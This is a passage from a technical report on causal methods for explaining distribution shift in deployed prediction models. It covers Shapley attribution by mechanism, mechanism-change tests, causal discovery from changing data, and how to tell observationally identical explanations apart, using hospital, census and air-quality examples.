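$$w_i=\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x_i,\mathrm{pa}_i)}{P(\text{old}\mid x_i,\mathrm{pa}_i)}\times\frac{P(\text{old}\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)}{P(\text{new}\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)}.$$

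One classifier estimates the left-hand ratio from the variable and its parents. Another estimates the right-hand ratio from the parents alone.

The effect of changing one mechanism can depend on which others have already changed. Suppose the hospital example has only the two younger age groups, and the share aged 40 to 64 rises from 25% to 75%. Changing only the ages raises the error rate from 12.5% to 17.5%, and so does changing only the relation. Changing both raises it to 32.5%, so the first change adds 5 points and the second adds 15, in either order.

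The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, averages over every possible order. With $n$ mechanisms, mechanism $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\not\ni i}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big].$$

In the example, the ages and the relation receive 10 points each. With exact weights, the attributions always add up to the total change, and a mechanism receives zero if it hasn't changed or if its change doesn't affect the loss. The number of sets doubles with each additional mechanism, so large graphs need approximations.

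In Example A, a diagnostic code reversed its meaning and the error rate rose by 80 points. With the correct graph, in which the disease causes the symptom and the code, the Shapley method assigns the whole rise to $P(Z\mid Y)$, the mechanism of the code. If the analyst wrongly drew the arrows from the inputs to the disease, the method would assign 71.4 points to $P(Y\mid X)$ and 8.6 to the inputs, the same split that DISDE gives. The data are identical in each case, so the basis for attributing the rise to the code is the graph.

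### Case studies of the Shapley method

Zhang and colleagues ran one simulation that closely resembles the failures in this report. A yes-or-no variable $G$ strongly predicted the outcome and also influenced two of the model's three inputs. $G$ was not itself an input, but it could be inferred from those two. When only $P(Y\mid G)$ changed, the method correctly assigned the whole change in performance to it, because the analyst had a record of $G$. Zhang and colleagues describe this change as label shift, but $G$ was equally likely to be yes or no, so $P(Y=1)$ stayed at one half throughout.

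In another study, a model trained on intensive care records from hospitals in the American Midwest predicted deaths in the South, where only 250 cases were available. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the change in age distribution. The researchers had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data, so this result was partly a check on the method. Collecting more data on older patients reduced the performance gap by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the few Southern cases or on the merged data.

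On tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the drop in tumour-detection performance to changes in $P(X)$. The researchers assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists label tumours by looking at the images. The result fits Liu and colleagues' view that changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ are less common in image data, where the image usually contains what a person needs to label it.

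### What the methods require

| | DISDE | Shapley attribution by mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | from both populations | from both populations |
| Overlap | some shared inputs | everything the new mechanisms can produce must also be possible under the old ones |
| Causal graph | not needed | needed, with every variable recorded |
| Result | parts for $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ | one part for each mechanism |

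DISDE requires less overlap between the two populations than the Shapley method does. In the hospital example, DISDE puts the patients aged 65 and over into the term for new inputs. The Shapley method can't handle them, because reweighting younger patients can't produce older ones. DISDE fails only if the two populations share no inputs, but if the overlap is small, its estimate of the changed relation describes few people.

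Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, object that analysts rarely know the full graph, so their method estimates each input's importance without one. For a chosen set of inputs, it updates the model of the old risk using only those inputs, then measures how well the update explains the change in loss across different kinds of cases. A Shapley calculation turns these scores into an importance value for each input, with a confidence interval. However, the updates are hypothetical and may not match the real causal process. Feng and colleagues also note that a high importance value may reflect a real difference in the input's effect, measurement error, a different definition of the outcome or a missing variable.

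### When the input distribution stays the same

If $P(X)$ is the same in both populations, the shared distribution equals both, so DISDE's two terms for changed inputs are zero and DISDE attributes the whole drop to the change in $P(Y\mid X)$. The analyst can compute that drop without a classifier by subtracting the old average loss from the new one. In practice, a classifier will detect some chance differences between two samples, so the estimated input terms will rarely be exactly zero.

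Stable per-feature marginals aren't enough for this result, which is why DISDE assigned 8.6 points to the inputs in example A.

A relation can change without adding to the overall performance drop, because gains in some groups can cancel losses in others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether a changed relation has caused a large drop in any subgroup. The analyst sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop in advance.

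Even a correct attribution to $P(Y\mid X)$ doesn't identify the cause. In example B, where a hidden variable $C$ affects both the outcome and the only input, DISDE assigns the whole rise in errors to $P(Y\mid X)$. The relation between $C$ and the input had reversed, but the data would look exactly the same if the relation between $C$ and the outcome had reversed instead. The Shapley method could distinguish these explanations only with data on $C$.

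## Finding which mechanism changed

A change in $P(Y\mid X)$ can come from the outcome's own mechanism, from the mechanism of one of its effects, or from an unrecorded variable. To tell these apart, an analyst has to examine the mechanisms one at a time, which is fairly easy with a causal graph and much harder without one.

### Testing each variable against its direct causes

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, give a procedure for a known graph. The analyst pools the old and new samples and adds a variable $A$ that records which sample each case came from. For every variable $X_j$, the analyst then tests whether

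$$X_j \perp A\mid \mathrm{PA}_j,$$

which means that $X_j$ is independent of the sample given its direct causes. If so, its mechanism has not changed. This is the earlier test of $P(Y\mid X)$, run once per variable, so it has the same difficulties with continuous causes.

We can try it on a case with stable marginals by adding a risk factor $R$ for the disease to example A, where new software reverses the meaning of the diagnostic code $Z$.

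| Variable | Share equal to 1, both periods | Direct cause | Agrees with its cause, before | Agrees with its cause, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factor $R$ | 50% | none | – | – |
| Disease $Y$ | 50% | $R$ | 80% | 80% |
| Symptom $S$ | 50% | $Y$ | 75% | 75% |
| Code $Z$ | 50% | $Y$ | 90% | 10% |

With 400 patients per period, about 180 of the 200 ill patients have the code before the change and about 20 have it afterwards, so the test easily rejects the hypothesis that the mechanism for $Z$ is unchanged. The other three mechanisms are the same in both periods. Because there are four tests, each needs a stricter threshold, as with the correlation monitors described earlier.

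The result depends on which variables the test conditions on. Testing each variable alone would find no change. Kulinski and colleagues test each sensor given all the others, but doing the same here would flag the disease as well as the code, because $P(Y\mid R,S,Z)$ changes too.

Budhathoki and colleagues also measure how much each mechanism contributes. With $P$ for the old distribution and $\tilde P$ for the new one, the KL divergence between the joint distributions splits exactly:

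$$D(\tilde P\,\|\,P)=\sum_j D\big(\tilde P_{X_j\mid \mathrm{PA}_j}\,\big\|\,P_{X_j\mid \mathrm{PA}_j}\big)$$

Each term is an average over the direct causes, weighted by their new distribution. In the example, the code contributes $0.8\ln 9\approx1.76$ and the other variables contribute zero.

A second version of the method uses the Shapley value to divide a change in one variable's marginal among the mechanisms, as in the attribution of lost performance. In the example, $P(Z)$ did not change, so this version assigns zero to every mechanism. When the marginals are stable, the analyst needs the joint version or a summary of several variables, such as how often the symptom and the code agree. Putting only the new $P(Z\mid Y)$ into the old model reproduces the whole fall in agreement, and replacing any other mechanism has no effect.

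Two fitted conditional distributions always differ slightly by chance, so an unchanged mechanism would usually get a small contribution. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore recommend first testing whether each mechanism changed. If the test finds no change, the analyst fits one mechanism to the pooled data and sets its contribution to zero.

The accuracy of the attributions also depends on how well the mechanisms are fitted. In simulations with two to five variables, each changed mechanism moved its variable's average by between 1 and 5 units. With 500 observations and linear regression, which was the correct model, the attributions had a combined error of 0.29 on average, and the error was larger with boosted trees.

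Budhathoki and colleagues applied the method to 30,718 records from the 1994 US census, comparing men with women. Their graph had arrows from education to occupation and from both to income. They attributed nearly all of the difference in the share earning over $50,000 to $P(\text{occupation}\mid\text{education})$. They suggest that men and women with the same level of education often study different fields, but the graph does not include field of study. The detected change may therefore be another effect of an omitted variable.

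A wrong graph can lead to a confident wrong answer, as it can when attributing lost performance. A graph in which the code causes the disease, and the disease causes the risk factor and the symptom, fits the four-variable data equally well. With that graph, the same test would find that $P(Y\mid Z)$ had changed and assign the full 1.76 to the disease. Common sense rules out that graph here, but it may not help with 50 unfamiliar measurements.

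### Learning the graph from the change

Changes between datasets can themselves reveal the direction of arrows. CD-NOD, a method for causal discovery from nonstationary data that Huang and colleagues published in 2020, adds the time or dataset as an extra variable. Perry and colleagues describe its two stages:

1. Run the PC algorithm on the pooled data. This algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line if it finds the pair independent, either outright or given some of the others. A remaining line from the time variable marks a changed mechanism and helps to orient nearby arrows.
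2. For arrows that are still undecided, compare how the mechanisms vary. Under the correct direction, changes in the cause's distribution should carry no information about changes in the effect's mechanism.

CD-NOD allows any form of relation between variables. It also allows hidden common causes that depend only on time or dataset and are therefore constant within each dataset. But it assumes faithfulness, which the four-variable example violates. $Z$ is independent of the period, so the algorithm deletes the line between them. When the two periods are pooled in equal numbers, $Z$ also agrees with $Y$ exactly half the time, so the algorithm deletes the line between $Z$ and $Y$ too. The first stage would wrongly show no changed mechanism and no relation between the code and the disease.

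Perry and colleagues' Mechanism Shift Score compares datasets in pairs instead of pooling them all. It starts from a set of candidate graphs that imply the same independences, called a Markov equivalence class. For each graph $G$, it counts how many conditional distributions change:

$$\mathrm{MSS}(G)=\sum_j\sum_{e<e'}\mathbf 1\big[P^{e}(X_j\mid \mathrm{PA}_j^G)\ne P^{e'}(X_j\mid \mathrm{PA}_j^G)\big]$$

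Here $e$ and $e'$ are two datasets, and the bracket equals 1 if the distributions differ. Perry and colleagues prove that no candidate has a lower score than the true graph. They assume faithfulness, the same arrows in every dataset, and no hidden common cause that varies within a dataset.

The true graph may tie with others. If each mechanism differs between two datasets with probability $\rho$, the chance that the true graph alone has the lowest score is at least

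$$1-K\big(1-\rho(1-\rho)\big)^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor},$$

where $K$ is the number of candidate graphs and $n$ is the number of datasets. The four-variable example has four candidates. A 95% guarantee would take 32 datasets if $\rho$ is one half and 94 if it is one tenth. The bound is cautious, but it shows why very rare changes are uninformative. Very frequent changes are uninformative for the opposite reason, because nearly every conditional distribution changes under every graph.

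Stable marginals remove much of the information the score relies on. If 30% of patients were ill, reversing the code would change one conditional distribution under the true graph but two, $P(Z)$ and $P(Y\mid Z)$, under the graph where the code causes the disease. With equal class sizes, $P(Z)$ stays fixed and all four graphs tie at one change.

In simulations with six variables, the pairwise score recovered more arrow directions as datasets were added, while pooling all the datasets eventually did no better than the starting equivalence class. Perry and colleagues also tested the score on measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions. Most of the arrow directions matched the accepted network, and the mismatches were where other studies disagree. They took which proteins were connected from that network, so this tested only the directions.

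### Finding changed variables from the curvature of a density

*iSCAN* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2023) avoids assuming faithfulness by making stronger assumptions about the equations. Each variable must be a nonlinear function of its causes plus independent noise, and the noise must in effect be Gaussian. There can be no hidden common causes. Between datasets, a variable may lose some of its causes but cannot gain one that is absent from the underlying graph.

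The method uses the curvature, or second derivative, of the log density of all the variables. This log density is a sum with one term per mechanism. A variable with no effects appears only in its own mechanism's term, so with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the curvature with respect to that variable is $-1/\sigma^2$ everywhere. If the variable does have effects, their nonlinear equations make the curvature vary. The analyst can therefore find a variable with no effects by looking for one with constant curvature.

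Pooling the datasets then shows whether that variable's mechanism changed. If it is the same in every dataset, the curvature of the pooled log density is constant too. Otherwise the curvature varies. For example, let $X_1$ be a standard normal variable and let the equation for $X_2$ change from $X_1^3+N$ to $-X_1^3+N$, where $N$ is noise with variance 1. Neither marginal changes, because $X_1$ is symmetric around zero. With equal samples, the pooled curvature is

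$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x_2^2}\log q(x_1,x_2)=-1+\frac{x_1^6}{\cosh^2(x_1^3x_2)}.$$

At $x_1=1$, this is 0 when $x_2=0$ and about −0.93 when $x_2=2$, so iSCAN can detect a change that leaves every marginal fixed. The full procedure repeats three steps:

1. Find a variable whose curvature is constant within every dataset.
2. Check whether its curvature is also constant in the pooled data, and mark it as changed if not.
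3. Remove the variable and start again with those that remain.

This also gives a causal order for the variables. A further step uses that order to estimate each changed variable's direct causes in each dataset, which shows whether an arrow disappeared.

Chen and colleagues simulated networks of 10 to 50 variables with 500 cases per dataset, and changed the mechanisms of a fifth of the variables. iSCAN identified the changed variables more accurately than six other methods, including Budhathoki and colleagues' method, even when the noise was not Gaussian. The simulated changes were large, since each changed variable lost the influence of up to three causes. iSCAN's computing time grows with the cube of the pooled sample size, and it is not known how quickly its estimates improve with more data.

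On ovarian cancer gene data, iSCAN highlighted two genes, BIRC3 and PRKAR2B, that an earlier linear method had also found. This agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows which mechanisms really differed. The method requires continuous variables, so it can't handle the yes-or-no outcomes in most of the examples here.

### Mapping a deployed system

Part of the graph of a deployed model is already known, because engineers built it. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose drawing this part explicitly and connecting it to the outside world. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave and chooses promotions to keep them. An investigator who notices a change in the promotion rankings would work through three views of the system:

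1. The system view shows only the output of each subsystem, such as customer features, predictions and decisions. It indicates which team should investigate.
2. The subsystem view adds the intermediate steps and the conditions under which they run, such as the software version, parsing errors and how recent the data are. It can locate a fault.
3. The environment view shows causes outside the system, such as a service outage. It can explain a change when the investigator finds no internal fault.

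At each stage, the investigator could use the method of Budhathoki and colleagues to find the mechanism responsible. In the four-variable example, a record of the software version would probably show the cause immediately, because the code's meaning changed on the day of the update. The company would still need a suitable alarm as well as the map, because nobody would start the investigation if it monitored only the marginal of each variable.

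The proposal has not been tested in experiments. Leest and colleagues call for simulations first, then case studies of systems in use. They also point out that current tools are a practical obstacle because they usually track data by table or column, while this kind of attribution requires following individual records from the raw data to the final decision.

### Two explanations for the same data

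All these methods can fail if a hidden common cause varies within each dataset. Barboza and colleagues note that, in that case, observational data can't establish whether the outcome's mechanism stayed the same.

Patients go to ward A or ward B, and the outcome is whether they go home within a week. Patients in better health are more likely both to enter ward A and to go home early, but nobody records their health. At first, the ward itself makes no difference. Later, the share of patients who go home early falls on ward A and rises on ward B. The mix of patients may have changed. Alternatively, experienced nurses may have moved from ward A to ward B, lowering each patient's chance of going home early by 14.4 percentage points on A and raising it by the same amount on B.

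| | Before | After: patient mix changed | After: nurses moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden from the analyst** | | | |
| Patients in poor, middling and good health | 45%, 10%, 45% | 5%, 90%, 5% | 45%, 10%, 45% |
| Share entering ward A, by health | 20%, 50%, 80% | 20%, 50%, 80% | 20%, 50%, 80% |
| Home early from ward A, by health | 20%, 50%, 80% | 20%, 50%, 80% | 5.6%, 35.6%, 65.6% |
| Home early from ward B, by health | 20%, 50%, 80% | 20%, 50%, 80% | 34.4%, 64.4%, 94.4% |
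| **Visible to the analyst** | | | |
| Share entering ward A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Home early, ward A | 66.2% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Home early, ward B | 33.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

The last two columns have the same visible distribution, so data from more patients couldn't tell them apart. Half of all patients go home early in every case, so both marginals are stable too. The distinction doesn't matter yet for prediction alone, because a model retrained on the new data would be equally accurate under either explanation. It does matter to a manager deciding where to send patients. If the nurses moved, sending everyone to ward B would raise the share going home early from 50% to 64.4%, assuming the ward could cope, but if the patient mix changed, the share would stay at 50%.

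### What would separate them

Randomly assigning patients to wards would give the clearest answer. Under the patient-mix explanation, half the patients in each ward would go home early. Under the staffing explanation, 35.6% of patients in ward A and 64.4% in ward B would go home early. About 45 patients per ward would be enough to detect this difference with 80% power.

An experiment can sometimes be replaced by an instrument, a variable that influences which ward a patient enters, is unrelated to the patient's health and affects the outcome only through the ward. The number of free beds in ward A might qualify. Suppose that 60% of patients enter ward A on days when it has more free beds and 40% on other days, with the same 20-point difference at every level of health. If the nurses moved, 47.1% of patients would go home early on the days that favour ward A and 52.9% on the others. If only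 the patient mix changed, the share would be 50% on both kinds of day. Detecting this smaller difference would take about 1,200 patients for each kind of day. The comparison would be misleading if ward A had more free beds whenever the whole hospital was quiet, since quiet days might help every patient.

A proxy for the hidden cause can also help show which mechanism changed. Suppose a quick health score on admission puts 80% of patients in the correct group and 10% in each of the other two. Before the change, 17% of patients would score as middling. That figure would rise to 73% if the patient mix changed and stay at 17% if the nurses moved. This works only if the score is as accurate as before.

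Data from several hospitals or periods can also help. In the example, the share of patients entering ward A is stable only because the poor-health and good-health groups stay equal in size. If other hospitals had less balanced changes in patient mix, both their ward shares and their outcomes would shift, while moving nurses would affect only the outcomes. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because it relies on the hospitals working in the same way and on the two kinds of change not usually happening together.

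### A stable sensor as a proxy

*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) studies a proxy for the outcome instead of a hidden cause. Cheap sensors give readings $Z$ that depend on a pollutant's concentration, $Y$, and the weather, $C$. An accurate instrument measures $Y$ in the old data but not in the new. Choi assumes that the weather and the pollution may both change but the sensors respond to them in the same way, so $P(Z\mid Y,C)$ stays the same.

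The new distribution of readings in given weather is then

$$P'(z\mid c)=\int P(z\mid y,c)\,P'(y\mid c)\,dy.$$

Everything in this equation is known or can be estimated except $P'(y\mid c)$. If different pollution distributions always produce different distributions of readings, the equation has only one solution, and we can use the unlabelled data to find how the outcome changed.

However, the same readings can lead to different estimates of average pollution, depending on which mechanism is assumed stable. Suppose that pollution $Y$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in the old data and that the sensor adds noise with variance 1. In the new data, the average reading $Z$ rises from 0 to 2 and its variance stays at 2. If the sensor is stable, average pollution has risen to 2. If $P(Y\mid Z)$ is stable instead, as in covariate shift, it has risen to 1.

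Choi tested the method on 7,344 hourly air-quality records by constructing prediction intervals meant to contain the true carbon monoxide level 90% of the time. The table shows how often they did:

| Change | No adjustment | Covariate-shift weights | Stable-sensor method | Calibrated with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, sensors stable by design | 86.1% | 88.5% | 90.1% | – |
| Spring to autumn | 75.1% | 73.3% | 70.8% | 89.9% |
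| One year to the next | 43.7% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 88.6% |

The method worked when Choi made its assumption true, although its intervals were longer. Between spring and autumn, it did worse than no adjustment. The dataset's documentation reports sensor drift, but Choi's results don't show whether the failures came from that drift or from something else, such as weather changes within the four broad categories used.

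A weak sensor also causes problems, even when it is stable. In one calculation with 2,000 new readings from a sensor that responded only faintly to the outcome, the 90% intervals covered 83.9% of outcomes. More labelled data from the old population could not have closed this gap.

The stable-sensor assumption would be wrong in example A, because the "sensor" there is the diagnostic code, and its response is what changed. With the code as the only input, the method would make no correction, like the matching method for conditional shift described earlier.

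### Matching the response to the cause

The same fall in accuracy can call for different remedies. The table compares them by the model's accuracy after the change in three cases. The first is the earlier logistic regression on an input with the values 0, 1 and 2, where the outcome is positive with probability 20%, 80% and 20%. The shares of these values now change from 45%, 45% and 10% to 10%, 45% and 45%. The other two cases are the reversed code in example A and the moved repairs in the commuter example.

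| Response | Inputs shifted, model too simple | Code reversed | Repairs moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 53% | 10% | 20% |
| Reweight the old data | 74% | 10% | 20% |
| Drop the affected input | 53% | 75% | 50% |
| Record the missing variable | – | 90% | 80% |
| Retrain on new labels | 74% | 90% | 80% |

Reweighting helps in the first case because the old data contain the right relation and only the weight given to different inputs has to change. It does not help in the other two cases, where the old labels reflect a relation that no longer holds.

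The missing variable is the software version in the code example and the location of the repairs in the commuter example. Recording this variable helps only once the labelled data include both of its values, but the model can then handle another reversal. A model retrained only on recent data would fail again when the repairs moved back. If the outcome's own mechanism has changed for good, as with drug resistance, there may be no variable to add and no reason to keep the old data. Retraining on new data is then the natural response, although it has to wait for new labels.

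Dropping an unstable input requires no new labels, but it can discard useful information. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on one season and testing on the others. In the new seasons, a model with all the inputs had an average squared error of 51, while a model with only humidity and wind speed, the two inputs that seemed stable, had an average of 58. The full model's errors varied more, over a range of 105 compared with 35. The researchers chose the stable inputs using data from all four seasons, which a developer would not have before deployment.

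With a known graph, an analyst can sometimes remove only the unstable part of an input's relation to the outcome. Subbaswamy and colleagues give an example where a prediction based on $P(Y\mid Z,do(X))$ excludes the effect of the unstable arrow into $X$ but still uses the information that $X$ and $Z$ carry along stable paths. Any stable prediction based on an ordinary conditional distribution would have to discard both inputs. However, the analyst has to know which arrow is unstable, and the interventional distribution can't always be estimated from training data.
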